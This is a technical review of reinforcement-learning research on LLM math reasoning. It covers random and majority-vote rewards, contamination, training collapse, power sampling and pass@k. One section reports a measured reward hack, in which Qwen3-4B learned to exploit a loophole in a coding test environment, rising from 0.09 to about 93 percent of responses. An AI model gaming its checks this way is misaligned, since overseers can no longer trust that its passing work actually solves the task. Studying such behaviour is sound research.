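A model is *contaminated* on a benchmark if its training data included the benchmark's problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested for this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen could hardly have done this for so many problems without having seen them.

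Wu and colleagues then built a generator of new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. Correct rewards produced steady improvement on these problems, while random and incorrect rewards did not. Memorization could also explain why most gains disappeared on AIME 2025, but that test is much harder than MATH-500, so memorization is not the only difference between them.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorization inside the network. They compared the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions trained on rewards unrelated to correct reasoning. One of their measures was *perplexity*, which is low when a model assigns high probability to a text. During training on incorrect rewards, the perplexity of the correct MATH-500 answers fell, while the perplexity of the full text, including the question, rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. Yan and colleagues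 interpret the Qwen result as the model learning to go directly from a familiar question to a stored answer, while losing some of its general ability to model text.

They also copied internal activations from the trained model into the original one, one layer at a time, to find which parts of the network were responsible for the new correct answers. Copying the output of the feed-forward blocks, which other research has linked to stored facts, recovered much more accuracy than copying the output of the attention heads. Recovery stayed high up to layers 18 to 20 and dropped abruptly at layer 21. Llama showed no such pattern. Yan and colleagues report that they could strengthen or weaken the effect of contamination by rescaling particular neurons in these layers.

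This is good evidence that training changed how the model uses certain layers on MATH-500. It is weaker evidence that random rewards work by releasing memorized answers, for two reasons. First, the perplexity measurements come from training on incorrect rewards, which, unlike random rewards, depend on the response. Second, Yan and colleagues treated every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, but a model that had only become better at laying out its solutions would also have gone from wrong to right on some questions.

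Yan and colleagues used LiveMathBench as an uncontaminated comparison, and accuracy on it improved slightly. The same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to present its solutions in a more standard form. So some of the benefit doesn't seem to come from memorized answers.

Contamination can explain where the correct answers came from, but not why training made them more likely, because random rewards do not favour a memorized correct answer over a wrong one. That increase could have come from clipping, chance or a change in style that made the memorized answers easier to produce. Contamination and clipping could therefore both apply to Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

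### Starting scores that may have been too low

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised a more basic objection, about the scores models were reported to have before training. They compared the starting scores in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, including *Spurious Rewards*, with the model developers' own figures and with standardized evaluations. Most of the papers reported starting scores that were much too low. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model did under a proper evaluation.

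A model can score low before training for ordinary reasons, such as an unsuitable prompt, the wrong sampling temperature, a short limit on response length, or software that fails to find the answer in the response. Training can fix these problems by teaching the model to fit the test's format. The score then rises, but a better prompt could have achieved the same result without changing any weights.

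Experiments by Shao's team support part of this criticism. They found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B is very sensitive to its prompt, and that even unrelated placeholder text can help. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the team reports that one such prompt raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt without any fine-tuning, nearly as much as the 21.4 points gained by training with random rewards.

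The post also responds to the objection by reporting that the effects of training hold across several prompts. A low starting score can't explain the rise in code use either, because measuring code use doesn't depend on whether the software marks an answer correctly. Random rewards did change what the model does by default, but the objection means the 21.4-point gain is a poor estimate of how much better it became at mathematics.

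The figure for correct rewards has the same problem. If the original model can reach about 69 percent with a different prompt, correct rewards improve on the best untrained result by roughly 10 points rather than 29. Random rewards would then account for about 2 of those 10 points, rather than three quarters of the total gain. This comparison mixes results from different prompts and is only approximate, but it suggests that random and correct rewards look similar largely because both gains are measured from the same low starting point.

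### Identical responses and rewards, different models

In September 2026, *Probe with Participation Trophies* reported an experiment that separates the effect of the model being trained from the effect of its training data. The researchers took two checkpoints (saved copies) of OLMo 2, one from the end of pretraining and the other from 5 billion tokens later, during mid-training, which uses curated and more task-focused text. They sampled each checkpoint's responses to synthetic arithmetic word problems, assigned random rewards once, and trained both checkpoints on the same responses and rewards.

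Each combination was repeated 16 times. The last two columns of the table are derived from the paper's starting accuracy, mean gain and best final score.

| Source of the responses | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Mean gain (points) | Best run's gain | Mean gain of the other 15 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 7.0 | 0.2 |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 66.5 | 0.4 |
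| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 11.5 | 2.3 |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 43.5 | 11.7 |

The best runs are misleading. The mid-training checkpoint reached 80 percent in one run when trained on responses from the pretraining checkpoint, but the other 15 runs gained almost nothing on average. The difference between the two models doesn't depend on a single run when both are trained on the same responses from the mid-training checkpoint, with the same rewards. In that case, the mid-training checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the pretraining checkpoint gained only 2.9.

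The researchers conclude that the result depends on something in the model besides the quality of the responses it trains on. They call this *reachability*, or how far a model can improve from its current state under a given kind of training. The theory in *Exploration vs Exploitation* depends on how many sampled responses are correct, so it can't explain a difference between models that train on the same samples.

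The checkpoints' different starting accuracies complicate the comparison, because a model that starts with a low score has more room to rise than to fall, so random changes can raise its average score. Suppose random changes move the log-odds of a correct answer up or down by 2 with equal probability. A starting accuracy of 13.5 percent then becomes 53.6 or 2.1 percent, an average gain of about 14 points. Starting from 2.5 percent, the average gain is only about 6 points. This effect could account for part of the gap between the checkpoints even if training pushed neither in a consistent direction. The same calculation gives almost no average gain from 49.4 percent, so it can't explain the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

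The paper also compares two checkpoints that both started at 3.5 percent, which avoids the problem of unequal starting points. When trained with correct rewards, they reached 8.5 and 55 percent in their best runs. This shows that models with equal scores can improve by very different amounts, but not how these two would respond to random rewards.

The researchers also trained a series of OLMo 2 checkpoints in the usual way, with each checkpoint sampling its own responses. The figures below are mean gains in points over four runs with correct rewards and eight with random rewards.

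| Checkpoint | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining (34 billion tokens) | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| End of pretraining (3,896 billion tokens) | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| Mid-training (5 billion tokens later) | large gains, mean not given here | 26.8 |

The mean gain of 26.8 points comes from two very different groups of runs. Four of the eight runs rose from 13.5 percent to between 59.0 and 77.5 percent, so the other four must have averaged somewhere between a loss of 6 points and a gain of 4. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the mean change under random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. The experiment with shared responses used the checkpoint with the largest mean gain of the twelve.

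These gains are still hard to attribute to memorized test problems, since the researchers generated the problems themselves. Wu and colleagues found no steady gain from random rewards on new arithmetic, but that does not necessarily contradict these results. The studies used different models, and a gain that appears in half the runs at one checkpoint and in few runs at most others could easily be absent in another model.

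The researchers also replaced the questions with random tokens, so there was no correct answer to reward by luck. They trained a later mid-training checkpoint, which started at 20.5 percent, with 32 random seeds. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a final line, the best run reached 68.5 percent on real problems. When the whole prompt was random tokens, every measurement stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent. Although 68.5 percent is again the result of the best run, the runs without the instruction never varied that widely.

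Training can therefore improve arithmetic without ever rewarding a correct calculation. The most likely causes are general habits that the instruction brings out, such as writing out steps and finishing with a number in the right place. The researchers say the model may only have learned a more reliable way to generate answers it could already produce. Prompts also matter for Qwen2.5-Math. According to the same paper, Clay and colleagues found that random rewards improved the model when the training prompts were mathematical, but hardly helped on MATH when the prompts came from WildChat, a collection of ordinary conversations.

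### Which explanations survive

Unbiased algorithms leave performance flat when rewards are random, so common responses do not gain simply by collecting more of those rewards. Clipping can cause sharpening, since it produces a preference for the likelier option in the two-choice problem and lowers entropy in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But accuracy can rise without clipping, as it did in unclipped runs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

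Strong evidence supports both contamination and an unfavourable default prompt as explanations for Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 21.4-point gain on MATH-500, and together they leave little of it as evidence of better reasoning. Contamination is also possible for R1-Distill-Llama-8B but unlikely for OLMo 2 on synthetic arithmetic. There, a run seems to find a better way of answering by chance, and only if one is within reach of the starting model. The Llama and OLMo 2 models that did not improve in the original study fit this account, because they had no frequent behaviour that would have raised their scores if training had amplified it.

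*Checking the Checkers* describes the dispute as unresolved because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping settings and models. That is a fair assessment of the size of each contribution, which no experiment has yet measured within a single model. The results are clearer on the narrower question of how reward relates to frequency. Random rewards can make common outputs more common, but this effect comes from how the algorithm handles its own samples, and it is weak enough that chance can reverse it in an individual run.

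## What happens when the reward is the model's own agreement or confidence

Researchers can compute rewards from the model's own output instead of drawing them at random, for example by checking whether a response agrees with most of the others. The rewarded answer is then also the frequent one, so the two explanations make the same prediction for any single prompt. Training on these rewards often improves accuracy, but the improvement often doesn't last, and both results need explaining.

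### Training on a majority vote

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on test questions without using their answers. The model generates 64 responses to each question, and a program takes the most common final answer as the label. Responses that end in that answer earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. GRPO then updates the model on 32 of the responses. The label can change in the next round because the updated model generates new responses.

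Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.45, the correct answer with probability 0.35 and another wrong answer with probability 0.20. With enough samples, the first answer wins the vote. One expected policy-gradient step of size 1 then has these effects:

| Answer | Probability before | Reward | Advantage | Logit change | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.45 | 1 | +0.55 | +0.248 | 0.545 |
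| Correct | 0.35 | 0 | −0.45 | −0.158 | 0.283 |
| Wrong | 0.20 | 0 | −0.45 | −0.090 | 0.173 |

The first answer wins the next vote by a larger margin, and repeated training pushes its probability toward 1. If the first two answers swap probabilities, so that the correct one starts at 0.45, the same procedure raises accuracy from 45 to 54 percent in one step and eventually toward 100 percent.

Voting changes these proportions on average, unlike training on unselected samples, because the leading answer receives all of the reward but makes up only 45 percent of the samples. Real votes are noisier, and with 64 samples the answer with probability 0.35 would still win roughly one vote in five.

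For two possible answers and a vote among three samples, Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, calculates the average update exactly. If one answer has probability p, its logit changes in proportion to

p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

In an ordinary policy gradient with two responses, the last factor would be the difference between their rewards. Here that difference depends only on how often the model gives each answer. At p = 0.6, a sample of the more common answer wins its vote 84 percent of the time and a sample of the less common answer wins 64 percent, a difference of 0.2. At p = 0.5, the difference is zero.

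He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that the policy converges to the initial majority answer, and *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar proposition. The 2026 proof assumes that the majority answer stays the same and that every update makes it more likely. It therefore describes where training ends if the majority answer never changes, but can't show that it won't change.

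### The condition for gains across many prompts

If every prompt converges to its own most common answer, the final accuracy is the share of prompts on which that answer was correct at the start. Training therefore helps if this share is larger than the model's average accuracy. Written out for prompts whose starting probability of a correct answer is c, the condition is

sum of (1 − c) over prompts with a correct majority > sum of c over prompts with a wrong majority.

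This condition can be met even when most of the majority answers are wrong. In the example, a prompt with a correct majority answer eventually gains 55 points and one with a wrong majority answer loses 35, so a set made up of these two kinds of prompt breaks even when 39 percent of the majority answers are correct. Scattered wrong answers also help, because a correct answer can then win the vote with a small share of the samples.

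Zuo and colleagues trained each model separately on each benchmark. Besides mathematics benchmarks, they used GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after training, averaged over several samples per question.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
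| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

Contamination and a low starting score may account for much of the largest gains, as they may for the gains from random rewards. Some of the improvement probably comes from the model learning to finish its answers. On the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 25.9 to 71.2 percent while its average response shrank from 2,339 to 624 tokens, under a limit of 3,072. A response that reaches the limit before giving an answer cannot win a vote. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had shown little or no benefit from random rewards, gained 15 points on MATH-500, so voting seems to help in a way that random rewards do not.

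The condition above also implies that accuracy is capped at the starting model's maj@k, which is its accuracy when it answers with the most common of k samples. Several models exceeded this cap. On AMC, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B finished with an average accuracy more than 20 points above its initial maj@16. This couldn't have happened if the model had simply converged to its initial majority answer on each prompt. Some wrong majority answers must have become correct, presumably because of what the model learned from other prompts.

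### How training on wrong votes can still help

Zuo and colleagues call their explanation the "lucky hit". At the start of training on AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's votes were correct on 37 percent of the questions, yet 92 percent of the individual rewards were correct. The winning answer made up 16.6 percent of the samples on average. When it was wrong, most of the other samples were wrong too, but they differed from it and so correctly earned a reward of 0.

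This explanation is weaker than the 92 percent figure makes it seem. The model solved about 13 percent of AIME samples before training, so giving every sample a reward of 0 would have been about 87 percent accurate, but the model would have learned nothing from it. When a question has a wrong label, only a wrong answer gets a positive reward, no matter how many of the 0 rewards are correct.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) look instead at the whole batch in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. All prompts share the same weights, and at ordinary batch sizes a prompt's own gradient accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in its output. A wrong label therefore matters mainly if its gradient points in the same direction as those from other wrong labels. If each error is specific to its prompt, the gradients from wrong labels mostly cancel, while those from correct labels add up.

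For five Qwen and Llama models, they computed updates on the same responses with rewards based on votes and with rewards based on correct answers. They then estimated the cosine between the two expected updates, which is 1 when both point in the same direction. The cosine was 1 within the margin of error for every model. To separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their pattern, they also corrupted the correct rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Flipping 20 percent of the rewards at random left the cosine at about 1. Flipping 20 percent by a shared rule, which targeted the longest correct responses and the shortest wrong ones, reduced it to 0.29, and at 31 percent it was slightly negative.

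The comparison leaves out the hardest prompts, where voting should do the most harm. Wilson and colleagues could measure agreement only on prompts where the samples included both correct and incorrect responses, which was 164 of 256 prompts for Qwen3-4B-Base. When every sample is wrong, correct rewards produce no update, but a vote still reinforces one of the wrong answers.

In their training runs, learning did carry over from one problem to another. Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of 134 hard MATH-500 problems outside the training set. After 20 steps of training with majority votes as the reward, it was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Correct rewards raised maj@64 across MATH-500 more, from 74.7 to 84.5 percent, compared with 77.2 percent for majority votes. Single-sample accuracy rose by similar amounts, 26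 points with correct rewards and 24 with majority votes.

In an extreme test, He, Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 32 problems for which its majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers were correct, but scores on AIME 2024 and AMC had improved, so the gains didn't come from learning the correct answers to the training problems. The most plausible explanation, as with random rewards, is that the model learned general habits such as setting out a solution and ending it properly.

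### Votes with little agreement

For *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (April 2026), Yu, He and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question and grouped the answers by how often they appeared. Very common answers were mostly correct and rare ones mostly wrong. Answers that appeared moderately often could be either, and Yu and colleagues identify them as the main source of wrong rewards.

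They argue that GRPO makes this worse by giving responses with the winning answer larger advantages when fewer responses agree. If 4 of 32 responses share the winning answer, each has an advantage of 2.65. If 24 of 32 share it, each has 0.58. Most of this difference comes from subtracting the baseline, since the advantages are already 0.875 and 0.25 before dividing by the standard deviation. Dividing increases the ratio between them by a factor of only about 1.3.

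The paper's method, DDRL, assigns a fixed advantage of +1 to responses with the winning answer and −1 to the rarest other responses. In the example with 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, it would draw its negative examples mostly from the third answer and mostly avoid penalizing the second, which is correct, but it would still reward the wrong winner. A final stage fine-tunes the model on its own majority answers. The table gives average accuracy over AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500.

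| Model | Before training | Majority vote (TTRL) | DDRL without the final stage | Full DDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 23.0% | 45.9% | 47.0% | 52.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.4% | 40.3% | 41.5% | 41.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.5% | 35.3% | 39.7% | 39.8% |

For the Llama model, almost all of the improvement over TTRL came from changing which responses the model trained on and how strongly. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most of the improvement came from the final fine-tuning, which reinforces the majority even more, so noisy rewards can't be the whole reason ordinary TTRL scored lower on that model.

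### Rewards for low entropy and self-certainty

A vote needs final answers that a program can compare. Confidence rewards need only the model's token probabilities. He, Zuo and colleagues compared several, including these:

- Token-level entropy: the reward is minus the average entropy of the next-token distribution over the response.
- Self-certainty: the reward is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution to the model's next-token distribution. With two possible tokens it is 0 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and about 0.51 for 0.9 and 0.1.
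- Trajectory-level entropy: the reward is the average log-probability of the tokens in the response.
- Probability: the reward is the probability of the whole response.

When the reward is the probability the model assigns to its own response, it favors responses the model already produces often. For example, if three responses have probabilities 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, their rewards are the same three numbers, and the average reward, weighted by probability, is 0.365. Only the most common response has a reward above this average, and therefore a positive advantage.

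The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with trajectory-level entropy as the reward. The greedy answer switched between correct and incorrect on only three problems. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred, right or wrong.

On a large training set, the rewards failed in different ways. The probability reward led to very short responses because a product of probabilities gets smaller with every token. The two entropy rewards average over tokens, and the model raised that average by repeating easily predicted text. Self-certainty and majority voting did best, with a gradual decline. In these failures, the model produced outputs that scored as confident but did not resemble its earlier answers, so training reinforced already common outputs only in its early part.

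Confidence rewards also did worse than votes in the gradient comparison by Wilson and colleagues. After a correction for length, the cosine between the self-certainty update and the correct update was 0.94 to 0.97 on the Qwen models, but only 0.76 to 0.79 on the two Llama models. Self-certainty favours confident-sounding responses on every prompt, so its errors point in the same direction and don't cancel across prompts.

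### Collapse onto one answer

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, followed majority-vote training for longer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RLOO on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. Early on, the model improved about as fast as it did with rewards based on the correct answers, and its peak accuracy was roughly double the starting level. Trained on DAPO, a set of 17,398 harder problems, it peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75 percent of the final score it reached with correct-answer rewards. Its accuracy then collapsed while the voting reward rose sharply. The model had begun to produce nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer to every question.

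A model that gives the same answer to every question earns the maximum reward, because every vote is then unanimous. Different prompts start with different majority answers, so the model would not have reached a single answer if it had only converged to each prompt's initial majority, and the winning answer must have spread from some prompts to others.

Whether training collapsed depended strongly on the number of training problems. He, Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on between 32 and 16,384 problems from DAPO. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, and the 512-problem runs collapsed with every seed. On the full set, careful tuning only delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps.

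Ding's explanation is that a bias toward one particular answer collects reward from every problem at once, while what the model learns about a single problem collects only that problem's share. With more problems, each one takes longer to settle on its own answer, which gives the shared bias more time to grow. In the two-answer model with three samples, the bias grows only while the problems are undecided, with probabilities between about 0.21 and 0.79. The number of problems needed for a collapse is roughly

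ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln(F*/F)),

where δ is the initial size of the shared bias, λ is how strongly it affects each problem, F is the starting value of p(1 − p)(2p − 1) for each problem's preferred answer, and F* ≈ 0.096 is the maximum of that expression. If the model starts with a probability of 0.75 for its preferred answers instead of 0.60, the threshold is about 27 times as high.

In a small transformer, removing the shared direction prevented the collapse entirely, and restoring it brought the collapse back. This strongly supports the mechanism at that scale. The formula is less reliable as a forecast. Its predictions from the network's initial state ranked the runs by risk, but they were right no more often than always predicting collapse.

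This also fits Wilson and colleagues' finding that the errors from wrong votes nearly cancel. Over nine steps of their run, the errors were almost unrelated from one step to the next, but they accumulated slightly faster than chance would produce. A small shared component could do no harm over 20 steps but ruin training after 1,000. Wilson and colleagues also expect errors to build up when training revisits the same prompts, but training on 32 problems hundreds of times over was stable. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that small sets are safe because every advantage is zero once the votes are unanimous, so the updates stop.

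They also tested some remedies. A small labelled validation set showed when to stop training. Training on the easiest third of DAPO delayed the collapse beyond three passes through the data, even when they chose the problems by majority size rather than correctness. Keeping the starting model's labels fixed throughout training kept it stable with similar accuracy. This is useful evidence about the cause, because fixed labels still include the wrong votes but prevent a growing bias from winning more of them.

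The outcome also depends on the starting model. With majority voting on DAPO, the share of correct rewards for the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B fell nearly to zero by step 200, while a version trained on reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 stayed above 80 percent. He, Zuo and colleagues found that, across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from training on correct rewards. Seven models is a small sample, but the pattern makes sense if the time to collapse and the gain from correct rewards both depend on how often the model's preferred answers are right.

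### Sharpening as a theory of self-improvement

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, give a general account of why a model can improve without outside information. They define a self-reward as a score the model assigns to its own responses, such as their log-probability, and sharpening as any process that shifts the model toward responses with a higher self-reward. Sharpening improves performance if the responses the model is most certain of are also the best ones. They argue that a model can contain "hidden knowledge" because its highest-scoring responses may be hard to find by ordinary generation.

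Greedy decoding can miss a model's most probable response. Suppose a response begins with token A with probability 0.6 or token B with probability 0.4, and three equally likely continuations can follow A, but only one can follow B. The complete response that starts with B is the most probable, at 0.4, compared with 0.2 for each of the others. Greedy decoding doesn't produce it because A is the more probable first token.

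The example also shows that "frequent" can describe either a final answer or a whole response. If all three responses starting with A end in the same answer, that answer wins a majority vote with 60 percent of the samples, even though the most likely response gives a different one. Rewarding agreement and rewarding the probability of a response would then push the model toward different answers.

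### Sampling from the power distribution

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) sharpen a model's output distribution without training the model. They raise the probability of each complete response to a power α and rescale the results to sum to one. With α = 2, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which rescale to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The responses keep the same ranking, so if the most likely one is wrong, sharpening makes that error more common.

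Reward training would also produce this *power distribution* if the reward were the log-probability of a response under the reference model. With a KL penalty of strength β, the optimum is the reference distribution raised to the power α = 1 + 1/β, so β = 1 corresponds to squaring and β = 1/3 to α = 4.

Lowering the sampling temperature acts token by token, so its effect differs from that of squaring the probabilities of complete responses. In the example with A and B, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of starting with A from 0.60 to 0.69. Squaring lowers it to 0.43, because each response that starts with A is individually unlikely. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) describes the difference as an extra factor at each token for the quality of what can follow it.

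Nobody can list every possible response and rescale the probabilities, so Karan and Du use a Metropolis–Hastings sampler. It cuts a response at a random point, generates a new ending, and keeps the old or new version by a rule that favours responses with a higher probability under the power distribution. After enough repetitions, the samples approximate that distribution. The sampler doesn't use known correct answers or a reward model.

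Karan and Du report that single responses from this sampler were about as accurate as those of a model trained with reinforcement learning, and sometimes more accurate. *Power-SMC* (2026) presents a method that targets the same distribution, runs 7 to 40 times as fast as the original sampler, and matches or beats it in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

The result does not carry over to every model and test. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied the method with α = 4 to Qwen3-4B-Base:

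| Problems | Greedy decoding | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 13.33% | 9.58% | 13.75% |
| AIME 2022–2024 (90 problems) | 11.11% | 10.00% | 10.00% |

Power sampling was no better than greedy decoding, and the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2 to 22.4 percent. More responses also ended in repetition, which resembles what happened to models trained on entropy rewards.

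When power sampling does match GRPO, the starting model could already produce responses good enough for that score, and its own probabilities were enough to find them. A developer could have reached the same accuracy without any reward. The match does not prove that GRPO works by sharpening, because two methods can reach the same average accuracy by solving different problems. Problems where the model's most likely response is wrong help distinguish the two explanations, because power sampling makes the error more frequent while a correct reward lowers its probability. A benchmark average mixes these problems with the more numerous ones where both methods favour the same response.

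Poor results from power sampling are just as hard to interpret. On AIME, the sampler tried to revise each block of a response ten times, which may be too few to approximate the power distribution. Even a perfect sampler might do badly because the model's most probable long responses are repetitive, and a developer could fix the repetition without teaching the model any mathematics.

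## Whether reward can raise a response the model rarely gives

Power sampling makes a model's most likely responses even more likely and can't raise the probability of an unlikely one. A reward can favour any response, however rare, but a policy-gradient method must sample that response before it can reinforce it directly.

### The sampling limit

If the model gives a response with probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in G independent samples is

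1 − (1 − p)^G.

If a model gives a response 0.09 percent of the time (p = 0.0009), the chance that the response appears at least once is about 1.4 percent in 16 samples and 21 percent in 256. Many training runs draw about 16 responses to each prompt and a few hundred in each step.

| Probability of the response | 16 samples | 256 samples | 25,600 samples (100 steps of 256) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 92% | nearly 100% |
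| 0.09% | 1.4% | 21% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 2.5% | 92% |
| 0.001% | 0.016% | 0.26% | 23% |

The last column applies to behaviours that can appear in response to any prompt, such as a layout or a shortcut. The correct answer to one problem has far fewer chances to appear, since the model can give it only when that problem comes up.

A rare response is strongly reinforced when it is sampled and rewarded. GRPO gives a single success among 16 samples an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 for each success when half the samples succeed.

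Growth is still slow at first. In the small policy with one logit per response, the logit rises in proportion to the response's probability, p, times its advantage. While the response is rare and its advantage is steady, 1/p therefore falls at a roughly constant rate. For a response that starts at 0.09 percent, 1/p is about 1,111. Doubling the probability to 0.18 percent lowers 1/p to about 556, and this takes about half of the time the response needs to become common. A plot of the probability would look flat for a long time and then rise steeply, even though the algorithm did not change.

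### A reward hack that rose from 0.09 percent

The clearest measured case of reward raising a rare response is a reward hack in Qwen3-4B. Researchers trained the model with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems, in an environment with a deliberate loophole that let a program pass without solving the problem. The loophole was not mentioned in the prompts. Before training, the model used the loophole or tried to in 0.09 percent of its responses. It began to exploit it within about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, about 79 percent of its responses to test problems were hacks, and another 14 percent attempted the hack alongside a correct solution. Counting attempts, as the starting figure does, the rate rose from 0.09 to about 93 percent.

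When the researchers trained the same model on the same problems without the loophole, the rate of hacking stayed near zero. The two conditions differed in whether the hack could earn a reward, so the reward caused the rise. Under the frequency explanation, a response this rare should have stayed rare.

The reward could still reinforce the hack only when the model produced it, which depended on the hack's prior probability. With 256 responses in each step, the starting rate gives one attempt about every four steps. At a hundredth of that rate, an attempt would appear about once in 430 steps, and the run lasted only 200. The hack also had two advantages over most rare responses. It worked on every problem, so successes on different prompts reinforced the same behaviour, and on hard problems most of the alternatives were honest attempts that failed.

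The final rate of hacks was lower, at about 21 percent, in a single run with a prompt that described the evaluation in more detail.

Reward has failed to make some other behaviours more common. The exact film quotation that Clay and colleagues rewarded never appeared, so training could not reinforce it. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a less extreme failure on problems that require a chain of four string transformations, such as rotations and letter shifts. Reward training alone stayed below 3 percent accuracy on 512 unseen problems, even with 80 million tokens of training. After supervised fine-tuning had raised accuracy to about 40 percent, reward training raised it to about 50 percent on half that budget. With a restricted set of transformations, the corresponding rise was from 48 to 61 percent. Each string problem has its own correct output, so one lucky success gives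 the model less to reuse on the next problem than it would with the hack.

### The dispute over new abilities

The hack was a simple trick, so its rise doesn't show that reward can teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current training doesn't do this. They compared trained models with their starting models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each (pass@1), but the starting models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32B starting model led its trained version by about 9 points with 128 attempts (pass@128).

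In Yue and colleagues' own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell. On AIME 2024, the starting model solved nearly every problem that its trained version solved. They concluded that training makes existing solutions easier to sample, and that the starting model limits what the trained one can do.

To see how the curves can cross, suppose a test has two problems, and training raises the chance of solving problem A from 30 to 95 percent but lowers the chance of solving problem B from 2 to 0.1 percent.

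| | Pass@1 | Pass@128 | Pass@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16% | 96% | nearly 100% |
| After training | 48% | 56% | nearly 100% |

On a single attempt, the model is three times as accurate as it was before training. At 128 attempts it looks much less capable than before, because it usually fails to solve B. At 10,000 attempts the difference disappears, because training made B's solution rarer without removing it.

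Falling entropy explains part of such losses. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's. This helped slightly, but the trained model still did worse than the starting model.

The pass@k results support the claim that reward can only reinforce responses the model already produces at least occasionally, but not the claim that it only reinforces common ones, because training can turn a one-in-a-hundred solution into the typical one. Discussions of these results often merge the two claims.

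*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, under greedy decoding, answered incorrectly before training and correctly afterwards. Before training, the model solved every problem at least once in 64 samples, but on average only 23.5 percent of its samples were correct. Training therefore made the model favor correct answers it could already give, mostly in place of wrong answers it had given more often.

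### What pass@k can and cannot show

A single correct program among thousands of samples proves that the starting model could produce it, but a run of failures doesn't prove that the model couldn't produce one. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that a softmax gives every permitted token some probability, so every finite response has a probability above zero.

Repeated failures do set an upper limit on a model's success rate. If a model fails k times in a row on a problem, its chance of success per attempt is probably below about 3/k, at the 95 percent confidence level. The limit is 2.3 percent after 128 failures, 0.29 percent after 1,024 and 0.018 percent after 16,384. A behaviour as rare as the Qwen3-4B hack would be absent from 128 samples 89 percent of the time, so a researcher who relied on pass@128 could easily have concluded that training had created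 it.

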